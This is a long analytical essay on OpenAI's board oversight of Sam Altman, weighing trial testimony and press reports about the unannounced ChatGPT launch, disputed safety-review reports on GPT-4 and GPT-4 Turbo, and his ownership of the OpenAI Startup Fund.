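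The outside directors also learned some things by chance, from a remark by an employee or a conversation at a dinner. D'Angelo asked about the Startup Fund, OpenAI's venture fund, after hearing about it at a dinner. Nearly everything else came from Altman or people who worked for him, so he largely decided what the outside directors heard. Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and could have told the others about a launch, but they may well have assumed that this was the chief executive's job.

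### From GPT-3.5 to the launch

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, outside programmers had been able to use its underlying language model, GPT-3.5, in their own software since March. For ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the model further for conversation and added a free web page where anyone could type a question.

OpenAI was also negotiating with Microsoft over a new $10 billion investment. Musk's lawyers said in a court filing, which Heath quotes, that Microsoft had told Altman OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the money. The launch may therefore have had a commercial motive, although ChatGPT was free at first and, by the lawyers' own account, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pressed for a paid version only once it was a hit.

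Altman seems to have made the decision to release ChatGPT. *OpenAI #10*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, discusses an interview Altman gave to Bloomberg in January 2025, in which he said he had "forced" people to ship ChatGPT when they thought it wasn't ready, and that he had expected it to go well from the start.

Few others at OpenAI seem to have expected much. The company treated ChatGPT internally as a "low-key research preview". The Atlantic reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened. Some who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. When the board fired Altman a year later, ChatGPT had about 100 million users a week, according to an essay by Altman that Zvi quotes.

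In a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, Toner said she found out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Business Insider's report of the same testimony, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, gives a slightly different account, in which Toner first heard of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board was aware of it.

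The two reports are consistent if the other director passed on the question and Toner then saw the screenshots, or if each reporter wrote down a different part of a longer answer. Either way, the news did not come from Altman. The employee's question suggests that at least one person inside OpenAI thought the board should know. The question would be stronger evidence of this if the employee asked it before ChatGPT became popular, but the report doesn't give the timing.

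It is less clear how the other five found out. Toner told the podcast that "we" learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, but this may be shorthand, since one of the five apparently heard from an employee. Zilis and McCauley complained about the lack of notice, but the reports of their testimony don't include where each of them first heard. For D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd, the reports contain only what Toner, Zilis and McCauley said about the board as a whole. One of those three men could have heard something informally. Hoffman, for instance, had helped OpenAI in its dealings with Microsoft.

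### Three accounts from former directors

Toner made the incident famous in a podcast interview released on 28 May 2024, a few weeks after she recorded it. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes a post in which she described it as her first long interview since OpenAI's investigation of the firing had closed. In the interview, she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting events at the company and in some cases lying outright. Her first example was about ChatGPT.

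She also said that Altman could always give an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single case, but that the directors acted because the cases added up until they could no longer believe what he told them. The ChatGPT launch could therefore support her argument without being a scandal in itself. Of her examples, it fits her harsher charges least well, because she alleged only that Altman had said nothing about the launch, not that he had said anything false.

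Toner repeated under oath that the board had no advance notice of the launch, and added that this hadn't surprised her. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she said, according to Robertson and colleagues. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) has the remark in almost the same words. The episode led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

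One silence is weak evidence of someone's motives. A chief executive who is hurrying out a small product may not think to tell the board. But for a board that depends on him for information, forgetting is nearly as bad as concealment, because the directors miss the news either way.

Zilis testified in person on the same day and was much angrier about it. She said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that such a massive thing had happened "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. She left the board in February 2023, so if she raised it as a director, she did so within three months of the launch.

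Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) dated this turmoil to OpenAI's preparations for the release. If so, the directors would have known about ChatGPT in advance, which would contradict Toner. The fuller quotation, about a "whole massive thing happening", reads more naturally as a complaint made afterwards, when it was clear how big ChatGPT was.

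There are reasons to be careful with Zilis's account. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers on the stand often differed slightly from those in her deposition. When she said she now recalled messages she had not remembered at the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, replied, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered." But Zilis does not seem to have held a lasting grudge against Altman. After his firing, she texted him that she cared about him as a person.

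Toner and McCauley corroborate her testimony about the lack of notice. The strength of the board's reaction is harder to confirm. "Entire board" can't be literally true, since Altman was on it, and "extreme concern" is hard to reconcile with Toner's lack of surprise, though she may have been both unsurprised and annoyed.

McCauley's evidence on ChatGPT is the briefest of the three. In her deposition, a lawyer asked whether each of six incidents had been a factor in the decision to fire Altman. One was his failure to inform the board before ChatGPT's release, and she answered "Yes." Three others concerned safety reviews of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Her one-word answer to a leading question shows that the launch was on the directors' minds a year later, but not how much it influenced their decision.

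### The replies from Altman and OpenAI

Before releasing the interview, the podcast's producers sent Altman a transcript and invited him to respond. Bret Taylor, who had become chair of OpenAI's board after the crisis, replied instead, saying he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to the WilmerHale review, which had found that the old board's decision did not stem from worries about safety, security, money, how fast OpenAI was moving or what it had told outsiders such as investors. He added that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return.

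Taylor did not mention ChatGPT. His list of things that had not worried the old board also omits statements made to the board, which were what Toner complained about. Everything Taylor said could be accurate and Toner could still be right about the launch.

Bret Taylor gave a more direct answer in The Economist, where he and Lawrence Summers, who had also joined the board in November 2023, replied to Toner and McCauley. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. They also said that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

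The point about GPT-3.5 is a good one, because a director could have worried about what the model could do since March 2022. But Taylor and Summers were explaining why the launch had looked minor, which is a reason for not telling the board and doesn't imply that Altman told it. Neither man was a director in 2022, and their praise for Altman's openness covers the months after the previous board had fired him for a lack of candour, when he had good reason to be careful.

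Altman came closest to disputing the facts in his Bloomberg interview. Of the story that he had not told the board he was going to launch ChatGPT, he said, "I have a different memory and interpretation of that." He added that he certainly had not presented the launch as something that would be a huge deal. In the answer that Zvi quotes, he didn't say when or how he had informed the directors. He may have mentioned a chatbot in passing and no outside director registered it, in which case both sides could be sincere. Nobody has produced an email or minutes that would settle it.

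In the same interview, Altman denied being sneaky. He would say only that, because he was moving so fast, "the board did not understand the full picture". This concedes a good deal about what the outside directors knew. Zvi thought Altman had failed to inform the board properly about ChatGPT, but saw this as one instance among many rather than a particular problem.

Altman testified that he felt badly about "the misunderstandings" with the board, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. They report no testimony from him about telling the board of the launch. Brockman, as president and a director, could also have told the others, but the headlines Slashdot collected from his two days of testimony are about OpenAI's early history, secret work for Tesla and his $30 billion stake.

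### Did Altman owe the board notice?

None of the three former directors, in the reported testimony, pointed to a written rule that required Altman to tell the board about a release, so there may have been no such rule for him to break when ChatGPT launched. McCauley's complaints about GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were different because they involved a review process that OpenAI already had.

Schizer's broader standard was that a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. "Complete" can't mean everything, because outside directors with perhaps three hours a week could not have followed every product decision. Without a rule for which events were important enough to report, Altman had to judge.

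Altman's choice not to tell the directors was ordinary, given what most people at OpenAI expected from the launch. The model was old, the company called the release a "research preview", and the boldest forecast was 100,000 users in a week. Many employees weren't told either, so Altman had not singled out the directors. It would be unfair to fault him for not reporting a success that nobody had predicted.

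His own later account weakens this defence. If he expected ChatGPT to do well and released it over the objections of colleagues who thought it wasn't ready, then he knew two things that a board with OpenAI's mission would have wanted to hear. The disagreement was the more important one. Staff can object to a launch for minor reasons, such as an ugly design, and it isn't clear what worried them in this case, but a director who knew about the objections could have asked.

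Altman may remember foreseeing more of ChatGPT's success than he did, since people who have had an enormous success tend to remember having seen it coming. If he foresaw less than he remembers, he had a better excuse for not telling the board.

If the six outside directors had been emailed about the launch a week earlier, they could have used their six of the nine votes to call a special meeting and delay it without any insider's support. They could also have asked what the company had tested, what worried the colleagues who were reluctant to launch, and what would happen if far more people used ChatGPT than expected.

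The outside directors probably would not have stopped the launch if they had been told about it beforehand. An honest email would have described a free demonstration of a model that developers had been using since March, and most directors would have read it and done nothing. The effects that later seemed most relevant to OpenAI's mission were the hardest to foresee. Bilawal Sidhu, who hosted Toner's interview, said that ChatGPT's release sent Google scrambling to put out its own chatbot, Bard. A director worried about a race between AI companies would have cared very much about that, but would have had to guess that ChatGPT would be popular enough to frighten Google.

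The missing notice probably made little difference to what happened on 30 November. It mattered more for the directors' trust in management and for their oversight after the launch. With even a short warning, they could have asked for a report after a week. Finding out from Twitter gave them reason to doubt that the chief executive wanted to help them do their job, which is the conclusion Toner drew. Zilis's complaint about the absence of "any semblance" of communication may be partly about the days after the launch, when ChatGPT's popularity was obvious and having failed to expect it was no longer an excuse for not telling the board. Her reported testimony doesn't say when management first briefed the directors.

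### What a board should hear before a release

A rule that management must report "major" launches would not have helped, because almost nobody at OpenAI thought this was one. A rule about new models would have missed it too, since GPT-3.5 was already in use. To catch ChatGPT, a rule would have had to depend on facts that were plain before the launch, such as these:

- OpenAI was opening a product to the general public and not only to developers.
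- People working on it had said that it wasn't ready.

The second condition is more valuable, but it relies on the chief executive to report that his colleagues disagree with him. A board that wanted to be sure of hearing about such disputes would need another source, such as a safety lead who could write to the directors without going through Altman.

The first condition is easy to check, and meeting it would have taken almost none of the directors' three hours a week. Management could have sent them a short monthly list of coming releases, with a note on who would be able to use each one, without asking them to approve anything. D'Angelo ran a consumer internet company and had become more engaged since the GPT-4 demonstration, so an item about a free public chatbot might have led him to ask how many users OpenAI was preparing for.

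The outside directors had the votes to insist on advance notice of releases. Toner had been on the board for more than a year when ChatGPT came out, long enough to get used to not being informed. She told The TED AI Show that the board had been working on better structures and processes before October 2023, but she didn't say whether these included advance notice.

Even under a reporting rule, Altman could have left ChatGPT off the list. But the directors could then have confronted him about a broken promise in December 2022, when there were still six of them. Without the rule, their complaint was about something he had never agreed to do.

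## What the board was told about safety reviews

Toner also said on The TED AI Show that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, a more serious complaint than the one about ChatGPT. In one of these processes, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body separate from the board of directors, reviewed risky models before release.

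She repeated the charge under oath, testifying that Altman had not given the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, Local News Matters reported. The evidence concerns new features for GPT-4, a test of GPT-4 in India, and the release of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023.

### How a review worked

Microsoft described the DSB in a document it prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates it to 26 October 2023, three weeks before the directors fired Altman. The two companies had set up the process in 2021, and it ran roughly as follows:

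1. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in a later product.
2. Staff wrote up the model's risks and what they had done to measure and reduce them. Where appropriate, they included the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave and of tests by outsiders.
3. The DSB reviewed the model, which included finding out what it was capable of.
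4. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the model as it worked inside a Microsoft product.

Microsoft said the companies had put several models, including GPT-4, through this process. In describing the DSB, it did not name the members, give the thresholds or mention any report to OpenAI's directors.

The missing names matter because, if Altman or people who worked for him held OpenAI's seats, a copy of the DSB's conclusions alone would not have given the directors an independent view. In the episodes that followed, the directors heard about reviews from Altman and got corrections from other sources.

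According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the DSB had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She still worried about its "fragility" when she gave her deposition. On her account, DSB approval never proved that a model was safe. But it was one of the few formal checks OpenAI had, so the directors needed to know at least whether a model had been through it.

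### Three features and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. thezvi gives the same account, but both summarise an article by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, so they count as one source. Neither summary explains what the enhancements did, whether any user received the two unapproved ones, or how Toner found out.

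Altman may have innocently thought that an approval covered all three features, or mentioned approvals he was expecting as if he already had them. Either way, the directors would have been wrong about the reviews. Until Toner learned otherwise, they had good reason to think that the reviewers had looked at the features and were satisfied.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them, months before OpenAI released the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for this. The test needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), and Microsoft went ahead without it.

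Altman's responsibility is less clear. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Thezvi, again summarising Hagey, wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it. Both could be true if OpenAI objected and then gave way. OpenAI was seeking $10 billion from Microsoft around this time, which may have made Altman reluctant to keep objecting.

The stronger complaint concerns what Altman told the directors afterwards. Windows Central, also drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that an outside director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had attended that meeting but, according to thezvi, had not informed the directors of the breach. Even if Microsoft alone was to blame for the test, Altman could have told the directors that their main commercial partner had ignored the joint safety process, which they would have wanted to know before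 approving a larger deal with Microsoft.

TechCrunch listed the India test among the red flags that led to Altman's firing. Thezvi considered it a serious breach because records of the Bing chatbot's behaviour ended up in the data used to train later models, which may have permanent effects. That argument is speculative, and the directors had reason to object without it.

Microsoft's own document would not have alerted the directors. Microsoft wrote that the DSB process had covered GPT-4, and that its staff had repeatedly tested Bing Chat for weaknesses before a "limited release preview". Both statements could be true even if the DSB's review came after the Indian test. But Microsoft did not mention India in its account of the launch, so a director who read it would have assumed that the review came first.

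### Which release Toner meant

Press reports disagree about what Toner was referring to when she said she was used to the board not being informed about things. Local News Matters linked the remark to Microsoft's unapproved release and to "the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4", which it said the board "did not know about" beforehand. Robertson and colleagues and Daily Journal linked it to the launch of ChatGPT.

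Toner was more likely talking about ChatGPT. Two of the three reports say so, and she had told the same story about ChatGPT on the podcast. OpenAI never had a model called "ChatGPT-4", so the reporter who used that name may have combined two parts of her testimony. The directors had also seen a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, though they might still not have known when it would be released. "Did not know about" may also refer to Microsoft's test. The quotations in the press are too short to settle this without the transcript of that part of her deposition.

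The evidence about India doesn't depend on the answer. If Toner did mean GPT-4's public release in March 2023, Altman had failed to tell the board in advance about a powerful new model, which would be worse than failing to mention ChatGPT. But the reports are too weak to hold that against him.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, in November 2023, the month the directors fired Altman. Toner testified that it came out without a review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) and that Altman had told the board it didn't need one.

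Altman may have been right about the rule. Only models that reached an agreed threshold needed a review, and an updated version of a model the DSB had already examined might not have reached it. Thezvi, who thought Altman deserved to lose his job, called the decision to skip the review "not crazy".

The charge of dishonesty is about a different conversation, between Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The jury watched her recorded deposition on the same day as Toner's. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati testified Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No."

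Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that his account did not match Altman's. As a precaution, she had the DSB review the model.

Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker. This fits the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, in which OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, called the same dispute "the Turbo matter".

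Murati said she got the model reviewed, but Toner said OpenAI released it without a review. Perhaps the review took place after the release. Or perhaps Altman told the directors that no review was needed, and Murati arranged one anyway without anyone telling them. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he answered, "I don't know." The DSB's records should show whether it did and when. If Toner was wrong, the directors' poor information hurt Altman, because they held the lack of a review against him when there had been one.

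Murati's testimony is strong evidence of what she heard, because she took part in both conversations and spoke under oath. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood Kwon or spoken to a different lawyer. Eddy seemed to be allowing for a different lawyer when she asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel at the time. Sutskever didn't remember Kwon's title. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, however, the head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him.

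Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, but she supported Altman's return in 2023. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid and truthful by the autumn of that year, she replied, "Not always." She also said her criticism was "completely management related", so she was not claiming that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

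The outside directors learned of the dispute from the memo Sutskever compiled for them. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". All its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, so Kwon's opinion reached the directors through Murati and then Sutskever. Eddy also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending the model to the DSB. Sutskever said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," though he had thought he did at the time.

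### The replies

Altman's reported replies are general, such as his testimony about misunderstandings with the board. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said, "That will be a better question for them."

OpenAI's most detailed response is Eddy's questioning of Sutskever. He conceded that he had no first-hand knowledge of what Kwon thought, whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, or what Altman had wanted. This weakens the memo as evidence. It weakens Murati's account much less, since she had spoken to both Kwon and Altman, and it doesn't affect the evidence about the three enhancements or the India test.

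Replying to Toner in 2024, Taylor said that worries about product safety had not driven the firing. That is consistent with everything Toner alleged, because a director can believe that a model is safe and still object to a false account of how OpenAI checked it.

According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer asked Schizer, Musk's expert at the trial, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Few directors would disagree, but Murati's testimony casts doubt on whether Altman released the model without a review.

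### Why a wrong answer is harder to catch

The outside directors knew soon after the ChatGPT launch that they had missed something, because the product was all over Twitter. They could complain, ask questions and demand notice of the next launch. With the three GPT-4 enhancements, however, they had been following the subject and already had an answer. A director would reasonably have moved on to the next item, whether they had three hours a week for OpenAI or thirty.

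Extra time does little for a director who believes a question has already been answered, unless that director routinely checks the chief executive's statements against documents. A larger board would have had the same problem, because all its members would have heard the same wrong answer at the same meeting.

This puts most of the responsibility for the first error on Altman, whether he was dishonest or careless. The directors bear more responsibility for what came later. Once Toner had learned that the DSB had approved one enhancement, not three, they had good reason to stop taking Altman's word about reviews and could have asked for the DSB's decisions in writing. If she found out before the end of May 2023, the outside directors still had enough votes to require this. In November, by Toner's account, Altman was again telling them whether a model needed a review.

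### What direct reports would have changed

The simplest remedy would have been for the DSB to send the directors a copy of every decision. This would have exposed the error about the enhancements at once, because the directors would have had one approval in front of them while Altman described three. Even directors with little time could have read a one-page decision.

Copies of the DSB's decisions would not have shown the directors the India test, because the DSB had not made a decision about it. The directors would also have needed a list of releases and trials, including Microsoft's, to compare with the approvals. They could then have asked about any model on the list that had no approval. Microsoft might have left a quiet trial off the list, but OpenAI's staff knew about the India test, and at least one of them was willing to tell a director.

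The directors needed a written record of exemptions from safety review in the case of GPT-4 Turbo. The record could have included why a model didn't need a review and who had decided that. If Altman had cited the legal department, Kwon could have confirmed or corrected the claim in one email. The directors would then have had Kwon's opinion directly from him, and would have known whether the DSB eventually reviewed the model.

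OpenAI adopted parts of this after the crisis. A Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore described a plan in which a team studying dangerous capabilities would report monthly to an internal safety advisory group. The group would then send recommendations to both Altman and the board. Altman and his leadership team could decide to release a model, but the board could reverse the decision.

In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to oversee major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). Altman sat on the committee at first and stepped down later that year. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had dealt with certain risks.

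Because recommendations now went to both Altman and the board, the directors could notice if a chief executive misreported them. The arrangement still relies on someone at the company submitting the model for review, a step Microsoft skipped in India.

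## The Startup Fund and other interests the board had to learn about

The OpenAI Startup Fund was a venture fund that carried OpenAI's name and drew on its technology, but Altman legally owned it. Toner says he never told the board that he owned it. The outside directors found out in 2023, about two years after the launch, when D'Angelo asked how the fund was set up.

In its public replies, OpenAI doesn't dispute that Altman owned the fund. It says he made no money from it, but that doesn't settle whether he had to tell the board he owned it.

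### How the fund worked

OpenAI announced the fund in May 2021. VentureBeat reported at the time that OpenAI managed the $100 million fund and that the money came from Microsoft and other partners. Altman said it would make "big, early bets" on a small number of companies, probably no more than ten. Those companies would get early access to future OpenAI systems, help from OpenAI's staff and credits for Microsoft's cloud service.

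The fund grew beyond its original target. By May 2023 it had raised $175 million from 14 investors, according to securities filings discussed in *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an issue of Nongaap's corporate governance newsletter. The fund had backed Descript, which makes video-editing software, and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers.

A company usually puts its own money into its venture fund and owns a share of whatever the fund buys. OpenAI put no money into the Startup Fund, as Quartz noted from the fund's website. The outside partners provided the cash, and OpenAI contributed its name, its models and some of its engineers' time.

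### What a general partner controls and earns

Like OpenAI LP, the fund was a limited partnership. In a venture fund, the general partner chooses the investments, signs the contracts and is liable for the fund's debts. The general partner is often a small company set up for that role, and here it was OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, LLC. Whoever controls that company controls the fund, even if all the money in it belongs to others.

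General partners usually earn money in two ways. They charge a yearly management fee, often about 2 percent of the money committed, and they keep a share of the profits, often a fifth, known as carried interest. On $175 million, the usual fee would be $3.5 million a year. Quartz put the fund's gross assets at $325 million in 2024. If the fund had sold everything for that amount, the usual carried interest would have been about $30 million. (This is only an illustration, since a gross figure can include money that investors have promised but not yet paid.)

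Massa and Galpotthawela (2024), in *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune*, found regulatory filings that listed Altman as owning more than 75 percent of the OpenAI Startup Fund. Steve Sharpe, an OpenAI spokesperson, told them that Altman had not invested his own money and would not profit from the fund's gains. The 75 percent presumably refers to the company that controlled the fund, because the limited partners had supplied the money. So Altman had ownership and control but, if Sharpe was right, no financial interest. Sharpe's reported answer doesn't cover who, if anyone, received the general partner's usual share of the profits.

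### When the directors found out

Early press coverage gave a director no reason to ask who owned the fund. *OpenAI launches $100m fund for startups with "big AI ideas"* (AI Business, 2021) described the fund as OpenAI's plan to invest in other companies. Clark later wrote in *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* that OpenAI had invested in at least 16 companies through it.

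Management doesn't seem to have explained the ownership to the board at the launch either. Toner joined four months later, so she could have missed a briefing, but D'Angelo had been a director since 2018 and still had to ask who owned the fund.

In the deposition extracts that Heath published, Toner described how this happened. Founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the fund's structure and possible conflicts with OpenAI's own investors. He then emailed the board, including Altman, to learn more. The directors first worried that the fund might be unfair to OpenAI's investors, since OpenAI was giving engineering help to the fund's companies and might get nothing back. Altman's ownership of the fund came out in the emails that followed.

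Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* dates the first discovery to the summer of 2023 and says the board took months more to learn that Altman owned the fund. If so, the directors waited months for a simple answer. However, Al-Sibai was summarising Hagey's book and misreported the original complaint as one about the fund not paying its investors. Toner's published account gives no dates, but the emails would show how long it took.

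Altman had not hidden his role from regulators. According to Nongaap, a securities filing of 24 May 2023 named him as manager of the general partner. A lawyer for the outside directors could have found the filing quickly, but only if someone had thought to look. Even then, it might not have alarmed them, because most people would expect a chief executive's name on the paperwork of his company's venture fund.

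Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund*, published on 15 February 2024, brought wider attention to Altman's ownership of the fund. A filing dated 29 March 2024 showed that he no longer owned or controlled it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*. Ian Hathaway, who had been a partner in the fund since 2021, took over.

### Speed and tax

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start quickly and that, "due to our structure", the easiest way was to put the fund in Altman's name. The spokesperson said OpenAI had always meant this to be temporary. When Hathaway took over the fund, OpenAI said the arrangement had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

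According to Lopatto and Field, Altman said at the trial that he held the position because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and there would have been "adverse tax consequences" if anyone else on the team had held it. He also said he had never received any money from the fund.

TBPN Digest reports that in 2023 executives gave the directors two reasons for using Altman's name, first tax and then speed. The change may have made the directors suspicious, but it doesn't show that either reason was false. The two are compatible, since if tax rules made the other executives a poor choice, using Altman's name may well have been the quickest solution.

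Altman owned the fund for 29 months after it began raising money on 29 October 2021, a long time for a temporary arrangement. OpenAI ended it six weeks after the Axios story. The need for a quick start in 2021 doesn't explain why Altman still owned the fund in 2023. The tax problem might explain that, but Altman's answer doesn't explain why the owner had to be an executive when Hathaway had been working there from the start.

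Neither reason explains why nobody told the board. An email to the directors would not have delayed the fund or changed anyone's taxes.

### Control without profit

Fortune (2024) summed up Toner's charge as Altman failing to tell the board that he owned the fund while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. In her deposition, she said that he had "a financial stake in the fund". OpenAI denies this, and her published testimony doesn't mention any payment to him. She may have assumed he had a stake because general partners normally do. Any share of the fund's profits would have come from the start-ups it backed, so Altman could have had one and still truthfully said that he had no stake in OpenAI.

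But OpenAI's reply deals only with money, and Altman's control of the fund created a separate conflict of interest. A general partner normally owes duties to the limited partners, who included Microsoft. Altman therefore had obligations to Microsoft while negotiating with it on OpenAI's behalf. When OpenAI gave the fund's companies staff time and early access, he also had a say in both how much it gave, as chief executive, and who received it, as the person running the fund.

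Altman's ownership of the fund also affected the board's power to dismiss him. He was still its legal owner when the four directors removed him in November 2023, so they may have had no way to take back a fund that carried OpenAI's name and had OpenAI's largest backer as an investor. Any board would want to know that before deciding whether to replace a chief executive. Axios asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if he had stayed fired, and OpenAI did not answer.

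The New York Times reported, in a passage that Nongaap quotes, that some directors worried Altman was using the fund to escape accountability to the nonprofit. The fund's structure made that possible, but that isn't evidence that he did it.

Altman could also have gained something other than fees, such as closer relationships with investors. The University of Michigan, an investor in OpenAI, put $75 million into a new fund at Altman's own venture firm, Hydrazine Capital, in the first half of 2023, according to *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023). Michigan may just have thought Altman was a good investor, but directors judging his independence would have had reason to ask which of OpenAI's backers also invested with him personally.

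Toner rightly complains that Altman didn't tell the board about the fund in 2021, but her claim that he had a financial stake in it remains unproven. If he earned income from the fund, that would suggest a motive for keeping quiet, but he could have failed to mention a purely administrative arrangement through carelessness.

### Which directors had a stake in OpenAI

Altman's independence mattered because the 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a stake in the partnership and barred those directors from some votes.

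Sutskever and Brockman both had very large stakes. Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion when the board fired Altman, according to text messages that Heath described. Altman had no equity and, according to Sharpe, none of the profit-participation units that OpenAI gave some employees. But he confirmed at the trial that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

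In June 2023, Altman was one of six directors, and two of the others held stakes. If the 2019 rules still applied, who could vote on conflicts between profit and mission depended on how the board classified him. If his indirect interest didn't count as a stake, he and the three outside directors could vote. If it did, only the three outside directors could vote, and half the board held stakes, which would have broken the limit on how many directors could hold them.

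The Y Combinator interest may have been too small or too remote to count, and the Startup Fund was not a stake in the partnership. But the board was responsible for deciding whether either interest counted, and it needed the facts to do so.

### A policy that relied on self-reporting

A Form 990 asks whether a charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether directors and officers must declare their interests each year, and how the charity enforces the policy. OpenAI answered the last question in its 2021 return. Each year, the secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy and answered their questions. (The form asks for this explanation only if there is a written policy, so OpenAI must have reported one.)

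A reminder only works if people recognise their own conflicts. Altman could honestly have left the Startup Fund off a declaration of financial interests if he thought he had none in the fund. To catch the omission, Clark, the secretary, would have had to ask which outside organisations each person owned, ran or controlled, and whether OpenAI dealt with them. Checking the answers would have been awkward for Clark because Altman ran the companies that paid most of Clark's salary.

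The 2021 return describes another protection, a rule requiring contracts between the charity and its partnership to be on normal commercial terms or on terms that favoured the charity. But the Startup Fund belonged to neither, so this rule, as worded, did not cover the help that OpenAI's staff gave to the fund's companies.

A full declaration of Altman's other investments would have been long. Massa and Galpotthawela valued his holdings in Hydrazine's funds at $1.2 billion and in another group of funds, Apollo Projects, at $434 million. They couldn't value his stakes in many private companies because the companies don't publish that information. At Altman's 2025 deposition, a lawyer asked him which of the Y Combinator companies he had invested in had done business with OpenAI. Altman named Reddit but said he couldn't give a full list from memory and that "our conflicts committee keeps track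 of all this."

That committee would have been useful in 2023. In September of that year, Altman met investors in the Middle East about a project to make AI chips, and the board worried that he was not sharing all his plans, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. The directors had just learned about the Startup Fund, or were still learning about it, so their suspicion was understandable. The chip project may have been entirely for OpenAI's benefit, but the directors would have had to rely on Altman to tell them that too.

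### Helion

In 2021, Altman led a $500 million investment in Helion Energy, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. He later said he had put all his liquid net worth into Helion and Retro Biosciences, which works on extending human life. Brockman also had a stake in Helion.

While Zilis was on the board, the directors considered a proposal for OpenAI to buy a large amount of power from Helion. Local News Matters reported her testimony that this time the board knew about Altman's and Brockman's interests, and neither man voted. She still disliked the deal. Helion had not shown that it could produce power at scale, and Zilis called the proposal "super out of left field". *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that she said the discussions lacked "candor" and "substance".

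Keeping Altman and Brockman out of the vote did not give the other directors better information about fusion, and none of the outside directors came from the energy business. Any information they got from OpenAI came from a company whose chief executive and president both owned part of the supplier. An independent engineer's report would have addressed Zilis's doubts better than the two abstentions did.

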